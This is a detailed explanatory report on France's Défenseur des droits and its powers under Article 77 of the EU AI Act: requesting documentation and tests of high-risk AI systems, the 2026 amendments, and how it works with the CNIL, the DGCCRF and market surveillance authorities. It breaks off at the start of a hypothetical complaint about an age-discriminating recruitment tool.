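# France's Défenseur des droits as a fundamental rights authority under Article 77 of the EU AI Act

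## What the Défenseur des droits is and why France named it

The Défenseur des droits is France's ombudsman and equality body, an independent authority that handles complaints about public services, discrimination and police conduct, among other things. France has listed it under Article 77 of the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) as one of three national bodies that protect fundamental rights. These bodies can request the documents that companies and administrations must keep about high-risk AI systems. If the documents are not enough to determine whether an infringement has occurred, they can request a technical test of the system. Both requests now go to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act.

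The name Défenseur des droits covers both the institution and the person who heads it.

### The AI Act's vocabulary

Much of the AI Act's design comes from product safety law. A *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A *deployer* is a person, company or public authority that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes (Article 3(4), as summarised by Luxembourg's business chamber, Chambre de Commerce, 2024). A software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it is a deployer. A benefits office that builds a system and runs it is both.

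The AI Act places its strictest requirements short of a ban on *high-risk* systems. Some are safety parts of products such as machinery. Others are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III lists this second group, the only one that Article 77 concerns. Lisbon Public Law's *Quem protege os direitos fundamentais de sistemas de IA de risco elevado* sets out the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count as high-risk, so a police station's spam filter does not qualify. Those that do include filtering job applications, helping an authority assess someone's entitlement to a benefit, and helping police weigh the reliability of evidence.

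Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act. They can inspect a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Being on the Article 77 list gives an authority none of those enforcement powers.

### An authority that cannot compel

A constitutional revision of 23 July 2008 wrote the Défenseur des droits into Article 71-1 of the French Constitution. The organic law of 29 March 2011 (organic laws fill in the detail of constitutional provisions) then set it up. It is the only independent administrative authority that the Constitution mentions, as the institution points out in the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). It has five fields of competence:

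- the rights of people who use public services
- the rights and best interests of children
- discrimination and the promotion of equality
- the professional conduct of security forces
- the guidance and protection of whistleblowers

In these fields it handles individual complaints and works on prevention through training, studies and proposals for reform. The institution describes its authority as a power to know and a power to make known. It can obtain information from administrations and private companies and publish its conclusions, but its decisions are not binding.

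The Défenseur des droits can instead apply increasing pressure. Most admissible complaints go to mediation. Where the institution investigates, it may remind the body concerned of the law or issue a decision with recommendations. If the body does not act, the institution can enjoin it to do so by a set date, and if that fails, publish a special report naming it in France's official journal. For discrimination that amounts to a criminal offence, it can propose a settlement with a fine, which a public prosecutor must approve. It can also submit its analysis to a court, as it decided to do 120 times in 2025, and the judge may adopt its reading of the law in a binding ruling.

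The head of the institution serves a single six-year term, takes no instructions from the executive and cannot be removed. The appointment is political, because the President of the Republic proposes a name and the law committees of the two houses of Parliament can block it only with three-fifths of the votes cast. Claire Hédon held the office when France drew up its Article 77 list, and her term ended in July 2026. *Défenseur des droits : le Parlement valide la nomination de François-Noël Buffet* (Clavier, 2026) reports that Buffet, a senator, was approved to succeed her by 43 votes to 39.

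Buffet had been a minister attached to the interior minister. At the hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 85* (2026), the rapporteur, the Socialist deputy Hervé Saulignac, asked whether a man of power could become a man of counter-power. Buffet replied, borrowing a phrase from the jurist Georges Vedel, that the holder of the office owes a "duty of ingratitude" to whoever appointed them. The exchange did not concern AI, but it bears on Article 77 because the police, the benefits offices and the border services are among the likely deployers of Annex III systems. A Défenseur des droits who uses the new powers will therefore often be questioning the state.

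### Where the mandate meets Annex III

The five fields overlap with the annex unevenly.

| Field of competence | Annex III areas it meets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users of public services | Public services and benefits, education, migration | A system that assesses entitlement to a benefit |
| Discrimination | Employment, education, private and public services | Software that filters job applications |
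| Children's rights | Education | A system that assigns pupils to schools |
| Conduct of security forces | Law enforcement, biometrics, border control | A police tool that weighs evidence |
| Whistleblowers | No area of its own, possibly any | An employee who reports a faulty system |

In the AI chapter of its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2024* (2025), the Défenseur des droits says that AI touches all its fields, citing CV sorting, social network recommendations, administrative decisions and algorithmic video surveillance as examples. The institution also acknowledges that nobody had AI in mind when Parliament debated its remit. It nevertheless published a report in 2020 on how algorithms can automate discrimination and another in 2021 on biometric technologies.

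A third report, of 13 November 2024, covered individual decisions that public services partly or fully automate. When the law treats a decision as only partly automated, an official is supposed to make a real contribution to it. The Défenseur des droits found that officials sometimes made no contribution, citing Affelnet, which allocates places in upper secondary schools, and Parcoursup, which allocates places in higher education. In other cases, it found that officials approved the system's output without questioning it.

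Not all of this falls under Article 77. Annex III doesn't cover recommendations on social networks. It does cover admission to schools and universities, but software that only applies rules written by people may not meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Where Article 77 doesn't apply, the institution has to rely on its ordinary powers of investigation.

There is a legal limit too, because Article 77 concerns obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination fits easily, since much of French discrimination law implements EU directives, but national rules largely govern police conduct. The article's scope was still under discussion when the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) commented on a draft interpretative note. IHREC's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note* welcomed a broad reading that includes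 national measures implementing EU law and recognises that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies whenever national authorities implement that law. On that reading, more of the Défenseur des droits' work would qualify, though probably not all of it.

### The duty to publish a list

Under Article 77(2), each member state had until 2 November 2024 to identify its bodies and publish the list. It also had to notify the list to the Commission and the other member states, and it must keep the list up to date. The 2024 version of the text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, says that states "identify" authorities "which supervise or enforce" the relevant obligations, so a government is supposed to name the existing bodies that fit that description.

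Other governments have explained Article 77 in much the same way. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* page says it strengthens existing supervisory powers. In Ireland, the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation* presented the new powers as help for the listed authorities "in carrying out their current responsibilities". Being listed did not make the Défenseur des droits an AI regulator. It has the same five fields as before, and its decisions are no more binding.

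France's three bodies, as the law firm Bird & Bird recorded them in a survey accurate to 30 June 2025, are:

- the Défenseur des droits
- the CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), the data protection authority
- the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control

On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how member states carry out the AI Act, still counted three French entries on the Commission's consolidated list.

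The date of France's choice is less clear. The Défenseur des droits mentioned its place on the list in its annual report of March 2025, so France had chosen by then. Two months later, *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) named only those two countries as having missed the deadline. The Irish government published its list on 31 October 2024, and Luxembourg's list carries the same date. No comparable dated notice from the French government has been found, nor has an official explanation of why it chose these three bodies.

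The most likely reason is that the EU has legislated heavily on discrimination, personal data and consumer protection, and France already had an authority for each. The Défenseur des droits had also been publishing on algorithms for four years by the time it was named.

France did not include its national human rights commission, the CNCDH (Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme), among the three authorities it named. This may be because the CNCDH is a consultative body, and advising a government is hard to describe as supervising or enforcing. Ireland did list its human rights commission, but that body is also an equality authority.

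Comparing the length of national lists can mislead. Greece has four bodies and Ireland nine, while the Future of Life Institute's count ranges from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. The Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU's AI Act* names the Irish nine, which include an Ombudsman, an Ombudsman for Children and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission. In France, the Défenseur des droits does most of the work that these three bodies do, and one of its deputies has the title of Défenseur des enfants (defender of children). But the Irish list also includes the electoral commission, the media regulator and the environmental agency, and France's list has no equivalents of these.

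Luxembourg also has three bodies, but they are quite different. The Gouvernement luxembourgeois' *Autorités de protection des droits fondamentaux* (2024) lists the audiovisual regulator, the data protection commission and the labour inspectorate, but no ombudsman.

### What the institution had asked for

Long before its designation, the Défenseur des droits pressed for a larger role, mostly through Equinet, the European network of equality bodies to which it belongs. It published the French text of Equinet's *Pour une IA européenne protectrice et garante du principe de non-discrimination* (2022), an opinion on the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. That draft already contained the two powers that would become Article 77, to access documents and to request testing. Equinet argued that these provisions were the only explicit references to cooperation between the authorities involved, and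 that they caused confusion and risked duplicating work.

This stemmed from Equinet's objection to the whole design. Equinet doubted that market surveillance authorities could protect fundamental rights alone. These authorities come from product safety, and a product that may injure its user is a different problem from a system that quietly rejects one group of applicants more often than another. Equinet wanted them to be legally required to consult equality bodies whenever discrimination was at issue, with proper funding for the two to work together. It also wanted equality bodies to be able to file complaints that would trigger an investigation.

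By July 2023 the Commission, the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text, and the requests had become more practical. In *Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All* (2023), Equinet warned that equality bodies would be unable to cope with the volume and technicality of AI documentation. It asked for information that they could understand, and for technical help from the supervisory authorities when they could not. It also backed a Parliament amendment that would let equality bodies require a system to be corrected, withdrawn or recalled.

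That November, Equinet worked with ENNHRI, the network of national human rights institutions to which the CNCDH belongs. Together they represented more than 60 authorities in over 40 European states. In *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* (2023), they called for the new AI Office in Brussels, which supervises the large general-purpose models, to notify and cooperate with the bodies that Article 77 now covers. They also wanted these bodies to be able to complain in their own name, without an identifiable victim. People often don't know that an AI system has treated them unfairly, so a procedure that requires a victim to come forward may take a long time to start. In France, the Défenseur des droits and the CNCDH argued together for fundamental rights in a statement preserved in a repost by the consumer association Indecosa, *Defenseur des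 droits et Intelligence Artificielle* (2023).

They got part of it. The 2024 version of Article 77 requires documents to be "in accessible language and format", which partly addresses the worry about unreadable files. It also requires that the body requesting a test be closely involved in it. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority. But those authorities kept the power to order a correction or withdrawal, and Article 77 itself contains no general duty to consult the equality body.

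In its 2024 annual report, the Défenseur des droits devotes one sentence to its designation, saying that it "a été identifié" (has been identified) as one of the Article 77 authorities. In the surrounding text, the institution says it intends to continue its existing missions alongside other French authorities and its counterparts in Equinet. It neither welcomes the designation nor complains about funding.

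The networks objected again after the AI Act became law, when the European Commission proposed to amend it in its "Digital Omnibus". CNCDH's *Projet de prohibition des deepfakes sexuels au niveau de l'UE* (2026), a press release of 23 April, recalls the concerns that CNCDH had shared with ENNHRI and Equinet about the proposal, which was presented as simplification. The amendments passed in July 2026, and one of them changed how Article 77 authorities get access to files. According to an unofficial guide to the amended *Article 77*, they now ask the market surveillance authority, which must grant access.

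## How it can obtain documents and tests of high-risk AI systems

The 2024 text of Article 77 gave listed authorities the power to "request and access any documentation created or maintained under this Regulation". It did not specify who had to provide the documentation, so an authority could ask either the company that built a system or the administration that used it. The authority only had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request. The European Commission's page on the article still shows this wording, with a notice that it does not include the 2026 amendments.

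The 2026 amending regulation replaced that paragraph and added two more. Requests now go to the relevant market surveillance authority. Under paragraph 1a, that authority must grant access, and where necessary it must first ask the provider or deployer for the material, "without undue delay". Paragraph 1b obliges both sides to cooperate closely and assist each other, including by exchanging information.

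The amendment also widened the power by removing from paragraph 1 the 2024 text's limit to the use of "high-risk AI systems referred to in Annex III". Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025), in *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, a legal commentary on the original text, had criticised this limit because it left out general-purpose AI and the high-risk systems in regulated products. In its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission welcomed the limit's removal, though it disliked most of the proposed amendment. The power therefore no longer automatically excludes recommendations on a social network, which Annex III doesn't cover.

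In practice the gain may be small, because an authority can only obtain information or documentation that exists under the AI Act, and most of the documentation the Act requires is for high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must draw up technical documentation before marketing them, and the systems must automatically log events. Some deployers must also assess the systems' impact on fundamental rights. Most of these duties will not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

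Some requests may have to go to the Commission's AI Office, which now supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms, as well as many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Article 77 doesn't mention the AI Office, but it presumably covers such requests because the office has the same role as a market surveillance authority in those cases. A new Article 75a also limits the use of information that the AI Office collects with its investigative powers to the purposes of the AI Act. If that limit still applies once the Défenseur des droits receives the information, the institution could have trouble using the information in a discrimination case.

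### Conditions for access

The authority can request documents only if it needs them to fulfil its mandate effectively, and only within its jurisdiction. A request made to investigate a complaint about biased recruitment software should easily meet both conditions, but one made out of general interest in how a company builds its models probably would not.

Article 77 does not say who decides whether access to documents is necessary. This matters more than it did in 2024 because a market surveillance authority that disagrees can now hold up the request, and the article contains no procedure for challenging a refusal. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) argued that a request for documents needs only minimal reasoning, since the 2024 text required a "reasoned request" only for testing. The amendment did not change this, so the argument can still be made.

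The material must come in "accessible language and machine-readable format by electronic means". The 2024 text required both accessible language and an accessible format. Machine-readable files suit an analyst searching thousands of log entries, but they may be of little use to a lawyer. IHREC wanted the requesting body to be able to ask for an intelligible explanation, the raw data or, where necessary, both.

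Article 77(4) applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78, which protect trade secrets, source code, national security and criminal proceedings, among other things (consolidated text prepared by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. These rules are awkward for the Défenseur des droits, whose influence depends largely on what it publishes. It can still announce that a system discriminates, but it may be unable to publish the evidence that would convince an outside expert.

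### The powers it already had

The Défenseur des droits could demand documents long before the AI Act. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi organique relatif au Défenseur des droits* (2011), the definitive text of its organic law, requires a person or body under investigation to hand over any useful information on a reasoned request. They cannot refuse on grounds of confidentiality, except for secrets of national defence, state security or foreign policy. The Défenseur normally needs the consent of the person concerned to obtain medical information or lawyer-client communications. Trade secrets are not among the exceptions, so a company cannot withhold its source code merely by calling it confidential.

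The institution can also summon people to a hearing, and employees of the body under investigation must attend and answer. It can inspect premises, but if the occupant of private premises objects, a judge must authorise the visit. In urgent cases, the judge can authorise it without the occupant knowing in advance. When someone ignores a request for documents or explanations, the institution can give formal notice with a deadline and then ask an urgent applications judge to order any measures the judge considers useful. According to the English summary of its 2012 annual report, obstructing the institution's work may also be a criminal offence.

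The organic law allows the Défenseur des droits to act on its own initiative, without a complaint, even when it cannot identify the people affected. But if a criminal investigation into the same facts is already under way, it needs the consent of the prosecutor or the court before using these powers.

| | Organic law of 2011 | Article 77 as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the request | The person or body under investigation | The market surveillance authority |
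| Starting point | A complaint or the institution's own initiative | A need for the material within its mandate |
| Trade secrets | No ground for refusal | Protected by Article 78 |
| If the request fails | Formal notice, then a judge | No procedure in the article |
| Technical tests | No express power to require one | The market surveillance authority must organise one if the conditions are met |

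After the 2026 amendment, the Défenseur des droits can still request information directly from operators of AI systems. Article 77(1) now applies "without prejudice" to the powers that the listed authorities have under their own mandates. Recital 36 of the amending regulation explains that they "retain any power they have to directly request information from operators", a term that covers providers and deployers. Recitals are not binding as articles are, but this one supports the natural reading of the "without prejudice" clause, which is binding. For example, the Défenseur des droits can use its powers under the organic law to write to a benefits office about its software, without first going through a market surveillance authority.

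Article 77 gives the Défenseur des droits access to documents that might not otherwise exist, because the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to record how they built and checked them. An ombudsman can demand every file a company has on a recruitment tool and learn very little if the company never measured how the tool treats women. Article 77 also makes it easier to obtain documents from the provider. The organic law requires those under investigation to hand over documents, and in a recruitment case that may be only the employer. A software supplier that nobody has complained about could dispute whether the duty extends to it. Under Article 77, a market surveillance authority can ask the supplier for the file.

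The third addition is the right to request a test.

### Systems that the police build themselves

Under Article 78, when a law enforcement, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of a high-risk system for biometrics, law enforcement, or migration and border control, it must keep the technical documentation on its premises. The market surveillance authority can consult the documentation immediately or obtain a copy, but only its staff with the appropriate security clearance may read it.

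The rule does not provide for Article 77 authorities. Read literally, it lets a market surveillance authority open the file but excludes the Défenseur des droits, which oversees police conduct, even if the Défenseur's investigators have clearance. Article 77's grant of access to "any" documentation could support a broader reading, but an institution planning an investigation would be unwise to rely on it. The Défenseur might get a summary at most. Article 77 bodies also cannot open the restricted sections of the EU's database of AI systems, and IHREC proposed giving them summaries or redacted extracts of those sections.

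The rule applies only where the authority is the provider. It therefore covers a system that a police force develops, or commissions and puts into service under its own name, but not a finished product that the force buys from a company, because the company is then the provider. The rule also covers only technical documentation, not logs or other records of use. However, Article 78 separately excludes sensitive operational data from confidential exchanges between authorities, and police logs may well count as such data.

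When the Défenseur des droits investigates the conduct of security forces, the organic law may give it more access than the AI Act does. A public authority can normally oppose an inspection of its premises on serious grounds of national defence or public security, but under the Assemblée nationale text it cannot do so in these investigations. Investigators can therefore enter a police station and question people about a facial recognition tool. They can also request its technical file, which the police can refuse to provide only if one of the organic law's protected secrets applies. Neither law gives investigators access to a file covered by defence secrecy, but the organic law may let them obtain an ordinary file that Article 78 of the AI Act would keep from them.

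### The dispute over the intermediary

The Commission proposed that Article 77 authorities send their requests through market surveillance authorities, and bodies that would have to make such requests objected. IHREC warned the Irish government in December 2025 of "procedural gatekeeping", with delays and possible refusals before an investigation had properly begun. Equinet and ENNHRI repeated the objection in a joint statement of 12 March 2026, because they feared that Article 77 authorities would depend on market surveillance authorities' capacity and willingness to act. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent that statement to the Dutch senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026).

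They also feared that an official trained in product safety might pass on only the parts of a file that looked relevant. The official might leave out a note on how the developers chose their training data, which could be the most important page for a discrimination lawyer.

The two networks also argued that a rule letting equality bodies obtain information only through another authority could conflict with Directive (EU) 2024/1499, which sets standards for those bodies. Article 8 of the directive requires states to give them effective access to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred. The networks objected to the duty of mutual assistance because it could take up the limited resources of independent bodies. They suggested moving it to a recital, but the legislators kept it in the article.

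The case for an intermediary is mostly practical. A company that sells one recruitment tool could receive separate requests for the same file from an equality body, a data protection authority and a consumer authority. A market surveillance authority can collect the file once, and has enforcement powers if the company refuses. IHREC recognised the risk of duplicate requests and proposed a single national gateway for notifications and cooperation, but insisted that Article 77 bodies keep their direct access to companies and administrations.

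The EU's data protection bodies took a position between the two. These bodies are the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national authorities such as the CNIL, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The executive summary of their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) welcomes a central point of contact as more efficient. But they wanted market surveillance authorities to act as administrative contacts that carry out and transmit requests, which would leave those authorities little room to question the requests. The EDPB and EDPS also asked for a duty to reply without undue delay and for protection of the independence and powers of data protection authorities.

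The final text includes the duty to act without undue delay and protects the independence and powers of all Article 77 authorities. It doesn't describe market surveillance authorities as mere administrative contacts, so the worry about filtering is still fair.

The effect of relying on an intermediary varies by country. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that the powers of equality bodies vary enormously across the EU and that some lack basic tools. A body without investigative powers now depends on the intermediary for almost everything. The Défenseur des droits has lost less than most because it can ask a deployer directly and, if that fails, go to a judge. It depends more on the intermediary when it needs the technical file of a provider that is not under investigation.

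### Asking for a test

The amendment did not change Article 77(3), under which testing already went through the market surveillance authority. The Défenseur des droits can send that authority a reasoned request for a technical test only if the documentation is "insufficient to ascertain" whether there has been an infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and with the "close involvement" of the Défenseur des droits.

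Because documents come first, a delay in obtaining them also delays the test. Document requests may now cover more than high-risk systems, but paragraph 3 still provides only for testing "the high-risk AI system".

The AI Act doesn't specify what kind of test an authority can request. Article 77 doesn't refer to the Act's rules on trials in real-world conditions, and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler infer that an authority could ask for any type of testing. For a tool that ranks job applicants, one test would be to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or apparent origin and compare the scores. Another would be to measure error rates for different groups on past applications.

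The European AI Board, in which member states coordinate how they apply the Act, has worked on an interpretative note on Article 77. Its subgroup on Annex III was due to discuss a revised draft on 9 December 2025. According to the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, "close involvement" of the requesting body meant, in that draft, consulting it on the test plan, having a contact person there during the test, and sharing detailed outputs and conclusions with it afterwards. A "reasonable time" for organising the test depended on urgency, complexity and the capacity of the market surveillance authority.

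IHREC found this too weak. It wanted the requesting body to take part at every stage, because the choice of method can determine whether a test detects discrimination. A tool may be equally accurate for men and women overall and still reject far more older women than older men, and a test that never compares those groups will miss this. IHREC also wanted the meaning of "reasonable time" to depend on the severity of the risk and its likely effect on people, with indicative time limits and a fast track for urgent cases. An understaffed market surveillance authority could use the draft's reference to its capacity to justify almost any delay.

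IHREC proposed that documentation should count as insufficient if facts needed to assess an infringement are missing, unclear or inconsistent, such as where the training data came from or how often the system makes mistakes about people with a protected characteristic. Documents that the requesting body could not understand would also count as insufficient. That would help an institution with few engineers, because its inability to understand a file would be a reason to test the system.

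The December draft dealt with the 2024 text, so its discussion of direct access to documents no longer fits the amended paragraph 1, but its arguments about testing still apply.

### Who can compel a correction

The Défenseur des droits cannot force anyone to fix a system, even if a test shows that it treats people unfairly. If a company or administration ignores its injunction, the Défenseur's next step is a public report. Article 79 gives the market surveillance authority the power to compel a correction. When that authority has sufficient reason to believe that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the AI Act. If it identifies risks to fundamental rights, it must also inform the relevant Article 77 authorities and cooperate fully with them. Providers and deployers must cooperate with both the market surveillance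 authority and the Article 77 authorities.

If the system doesn't comply, the market surveillance authority must require the company or administration responsible to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, which may be shorter under other EU product legislation. If the company or administration doesn't take adequate action, the authority must provisionally restrict or prohibit the system on the national market and notify the Commission and the other member states. These measures count as justified if nobody objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case involves a practice the AI Act bans.

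The Défenseur des droits can contribute to a finding of non-compliance, since Article 79 provides for the market surveillance authority to reach it in cooperation with the Défenseur. But non-compliance with the AI Act is different from discrimination. A provider may have completed all the required documents and checks, and an employer may still use the tool in a way that breaks equality law. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. Under the draft interpretative note, as IHREC describes it, the market surveillance authority must consult Article 77 bodies before acting under Article 82.

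These duties to inform and consult may prove as useful as the power to request documents. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler doubted that authorities would use Article 77 much, because they cannot ask about a system if they don't know it may be causing harm. Providers must report problems to market surveillance authorities but not to an ombudsman. IHREC therefore wanted referrals before the market surveillance authority had decided whether to open a formal evaluation, and notification of serious incidents by the next working day.

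The Défenseur des droits has to use its ordinary powers to seek compensation for the person the system rejected, because obtaining documents and tests does not provide any. It can help the person prepare a case, and a court must hear its observations if it asks to present them. The settlements it proposes for criminal discrimination can include both compensation for the victim and a fine, which the 2011 text caps at €15,000 for a company.

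## How it fits with the CNIL, the DGCCRF and other French authorities

Article 77 requests go to a market surveillance authority, so the Défenseur des droits needs to know which one to approach. On 9 September 2025, the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, published a draft plan to divide market surveillance among seventeen existing authorities. The plan needs Parliament's approval, which it does not appear to have received by early December 2026.

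### The September 2025 draft

The draft divides the AI Act into "use cases", which include banned practices, transparency duties and types of high-risk system. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis on the website AI-Regulation.com, three authorities would oversee most of them:

- the CNIL, with 15 use cases
- the DGCCRF, with 14
- Arcom, the media regulator, with 7

The DGCCRF and Arcom would share almost all of their use cases with at least one other authority. The other fourteen authorities would have one to three each, generally in fields where they already supervise products. The medicines agency, for example, would take medical devices. Since the draft creates no new authority, most companies would deal with a regulator they already know.

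These totals are a poor guide to which authority the Défenseur des droits would deal with most. Half of the DGCCRF's use cases are regulated products such as toys and machinery, and only one, vocational training, comes from Annex III. The CNIL would cover all or part of seven of the annex's eight areas.

| Annex III area | Market surveillance authority in the draft |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | CNIL |
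| Critical infrastructure | Senior defence and security officials in two ministries |
| Education | CNIL, with the DGCCRF for vocational training |
| Employment | CNIL |
| Essential private and public services | CNIL, with the banking and insurance supervisor (ACPR) for financial institutions |
| Law enforcement | CNIL |
| Migration and border control | CNIL |
| Justice and democratic processes | CNIL, with Arcom for democratic processes and three high courts for systems that judicial authorities use |

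The Défenseur des droits is not among the seventeen.

Two directorates of the economy ministry would coordinate the scheme, with the DGE handling strategy and the DGCCRF day-to-day operations. The DGCCRF would also be France's single point of contact, a role that Mondaq's *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities* traces to Article 70(2) of the AI Act. The DGE would represent France on the European AI Board, and the DGCCRF would sit on its subgroup for market surveillance authorities.

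Under the draft, the Défenseur des droits would not represent France on the Board, which has been working on the interpretative note on Article 77. To influence the note through France, it would have to persuade the economy ministry. It can also work through Equinet, as it did while the EU was negotiating the AI Act.

Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* reports that a decree has created Ariane, which will shape how public institutions use AI and takes over the work of the state's digital directorate, Dinum. Ariane may know a lot about the systems ministries run, which could make it a useful contact in an investigation. But it belongs to the administration whose systems the Défenseur des droits might be investigating, and the 2025 draft, which predates Ariane, gives it no supervisory role.

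### Unequal positions among the three designees

France put three bodies on its Article 77 list: the CNIL, the DGCCRF and the Défenseur des droits. The draft would also make the first two market surveillance authorities. The CNIL would gain most, because it could demand the technical file of a recruitment tool, for example, directly from the provider, and would rarely need Article 77 for Annex III systems. The DGCCRF could do the same for vocational training tools but would have to ask the CNIL about recruitment tools. The Défenseur des droits would have no market surveillance role, so it would always have to ask another authority.

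That authority would usually be the CNIL, which is an advantage for the Défenseur because the CNIL is independent of the government and has long experience of inspecting how organisations process personal data. A request about police software, for example, would go to a body outside the interior ministry. A request about vocational training would go to the DGCCRF, which is part of a ministry, and one about critical infrastructure would go to ministry officials responsible for security. The Défenseur has more reason to worry about delay or selective disclosure in those two areas, especially if the ministry is promoting the system.

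Even an independent intermediary can have different priorities. A data protection inspector typically asks whether a company had a lawful reason to collect information and how long it kept it. A discrimination lawyer wants to know whom the system rejected and whether the employer can justify the difference. A company can satisfy the inspector and still have a tool that disadvantages older applicants. The CNIL might also already be investigating the same company and not want anyone else to alert it by asking for documents.

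Testing whether a system treats people differently by ethnic origin may require data about origin, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive and restricts. The CNIL would be organising the test while also enforcing that restriction, which could make it cautious. But because it knows the rules, it could also settle the legal questions early. Using pairs of invented applications would avoid much of the problem, since they require no data about real applicants' origins.

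The draft also provides for shared technical support from ANSSI, the state cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a state centre of expertise in regulating digital platforms. *EU AI Act Implementation* presents this as a way to give all the market surveillance authorities the same access to specialists despite scarce talent and limited budgets. For a discrimination case, PEReN looks more useful than ANSSI because the question is how an algorithm treats people, not whether someone can break into it.

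But the pool exists to help authorities check compliance with the AI Act, and the Défenseur des droits would not be one of those authorities. Its most obvious way to get the specialists' help is through a test that the CNIL or another market surveillance authority organises. It would have no clear right to their help just to read a file that an employer had handed over under the organic law.

The Défenseur des droits' dependence on the CNIL seems reasonable for testing AI systems but not for obtaining documents. Few ombudsmen could test a commercial AI system alone, but a request for a provider's file now has to go through an intermediary that may be busy or have other interests. The shared experts do not make up for this, because they cannot analyse a file until it arrives.

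### Existing cooperation

Under the French data protection act, the Défenseur des droits or a representative has an advisory, non-voting seat on the CNIL's governing college. The two institutions also collaborated on the 2020 report about algorithms and discrimination. A request from the Défenseur would therefore reach people at the CNIL who know the institution and probably some of its cases.

The CNIL and the DGCCRF have a cooperation protocol, updated in 2019, for sharing information and coordinating their checks on how companies treat consumers' data. It could serve as a model, but it does not involve the Défenseur des droits and predates the AI Act.

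Authorities are now expected to cooperate more in this way under EU law. The title of the amended Article 77, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *CHAPITRE IX*, includes "cooperation with market surveillance authorities". Recital 4 of the amending regulation, in the Council of the EU's text, also calls on the Commission and national authorities to avoid overlaps in supervision. Neither sets out a procedure for the Défenseur des droits and the CNIL to follow.

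An agreement between the Défenseur and the CNIL could fill some of the gaps. It could set a deadline for forwarding requests, require the CNIL to pass on complete files rather than a selection, and specify who chooses the method for a test and what the Défenseur may publish afterwards. The two could negotiate this before Parliament acts, but an agreement could not give the CNIL powers over companies that it lacks in law.

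### The missing law

The AI Act required member states to designate their market surveillance authorities under Article 70 by 2 August 2025. Bird & Bird found that France had not yet named any authority under that article. Other countries were late too. The Commission's proposal to amend the Act, in the copy published by the Sénat, lists delays in designating national authorities among the problems that threatened its application.

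The French government had planned to make the designations through a DDADUE bill, a type of bill that adapts French law to many pieces of EU legislation at once. It drafted the provisions for the November 2025 bill but withdrew them before submitting the bill to Parliament. The news outlet Contexte, cited in *EU AI Act Implementation*, linked the delay to pressing deadlines for transposing EU law. The Sénat passed the bill at first reading under an accelerated procedure, but more than a year after its introduction, Parliament still had not adopted it. Even if members had restored the provisions, the bill could not yet have designated any authority.

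The economy minister presented a second bill, a new DDADUE text, to the cabinet on 25 November 2026, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). Its 52 articles cover subjects including foreign investment, environmental crime and, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*, the AI Act. The official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, shows no stage after 25 November. The government may have changed the scheme since September 2025, so the earlier allocation is only a guide to what Parliament might adopt.

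France therefore seems to have entered December 2026 without a designated market surveillance authority for most Annex III systems. The Défenseur des droits and the CNIL can correspond about a recruitment tool, but the duty to grant access under Article 77 falls on a market surveillance authority, and the CNIL does not appear to have that status yet. If the CNIL demanded a technical file under the AI Act, the company could argue that the CNIL had no legal power to do so.

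There may be exceptions. By default, the AI Act relies on existing supervisors for regulated products and on the financial supervisor for banks' high-risk systems. The Défenseur could therefore argue that the ACPR must deal with a request about a bank's credit-scoring system even without a new French law. The Commission's AI Office can also receive requests about the systems it supervises, because its role does not depend on French legislation. For recruitment, benefits, schools and policing, however, France has not named the bodies that must provide documents, although it has named those that may request them.

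### A hypothetical complaint about a recruitment tool

In an invented case, a 54-year-old bookkeeper applies online for a job with a retail chain in December 2026. She has the required experience but is rejected within minutes. A former colleague tells her that the chain uses AI to rank applicants, and she suspects that the system marked her down because of her age.

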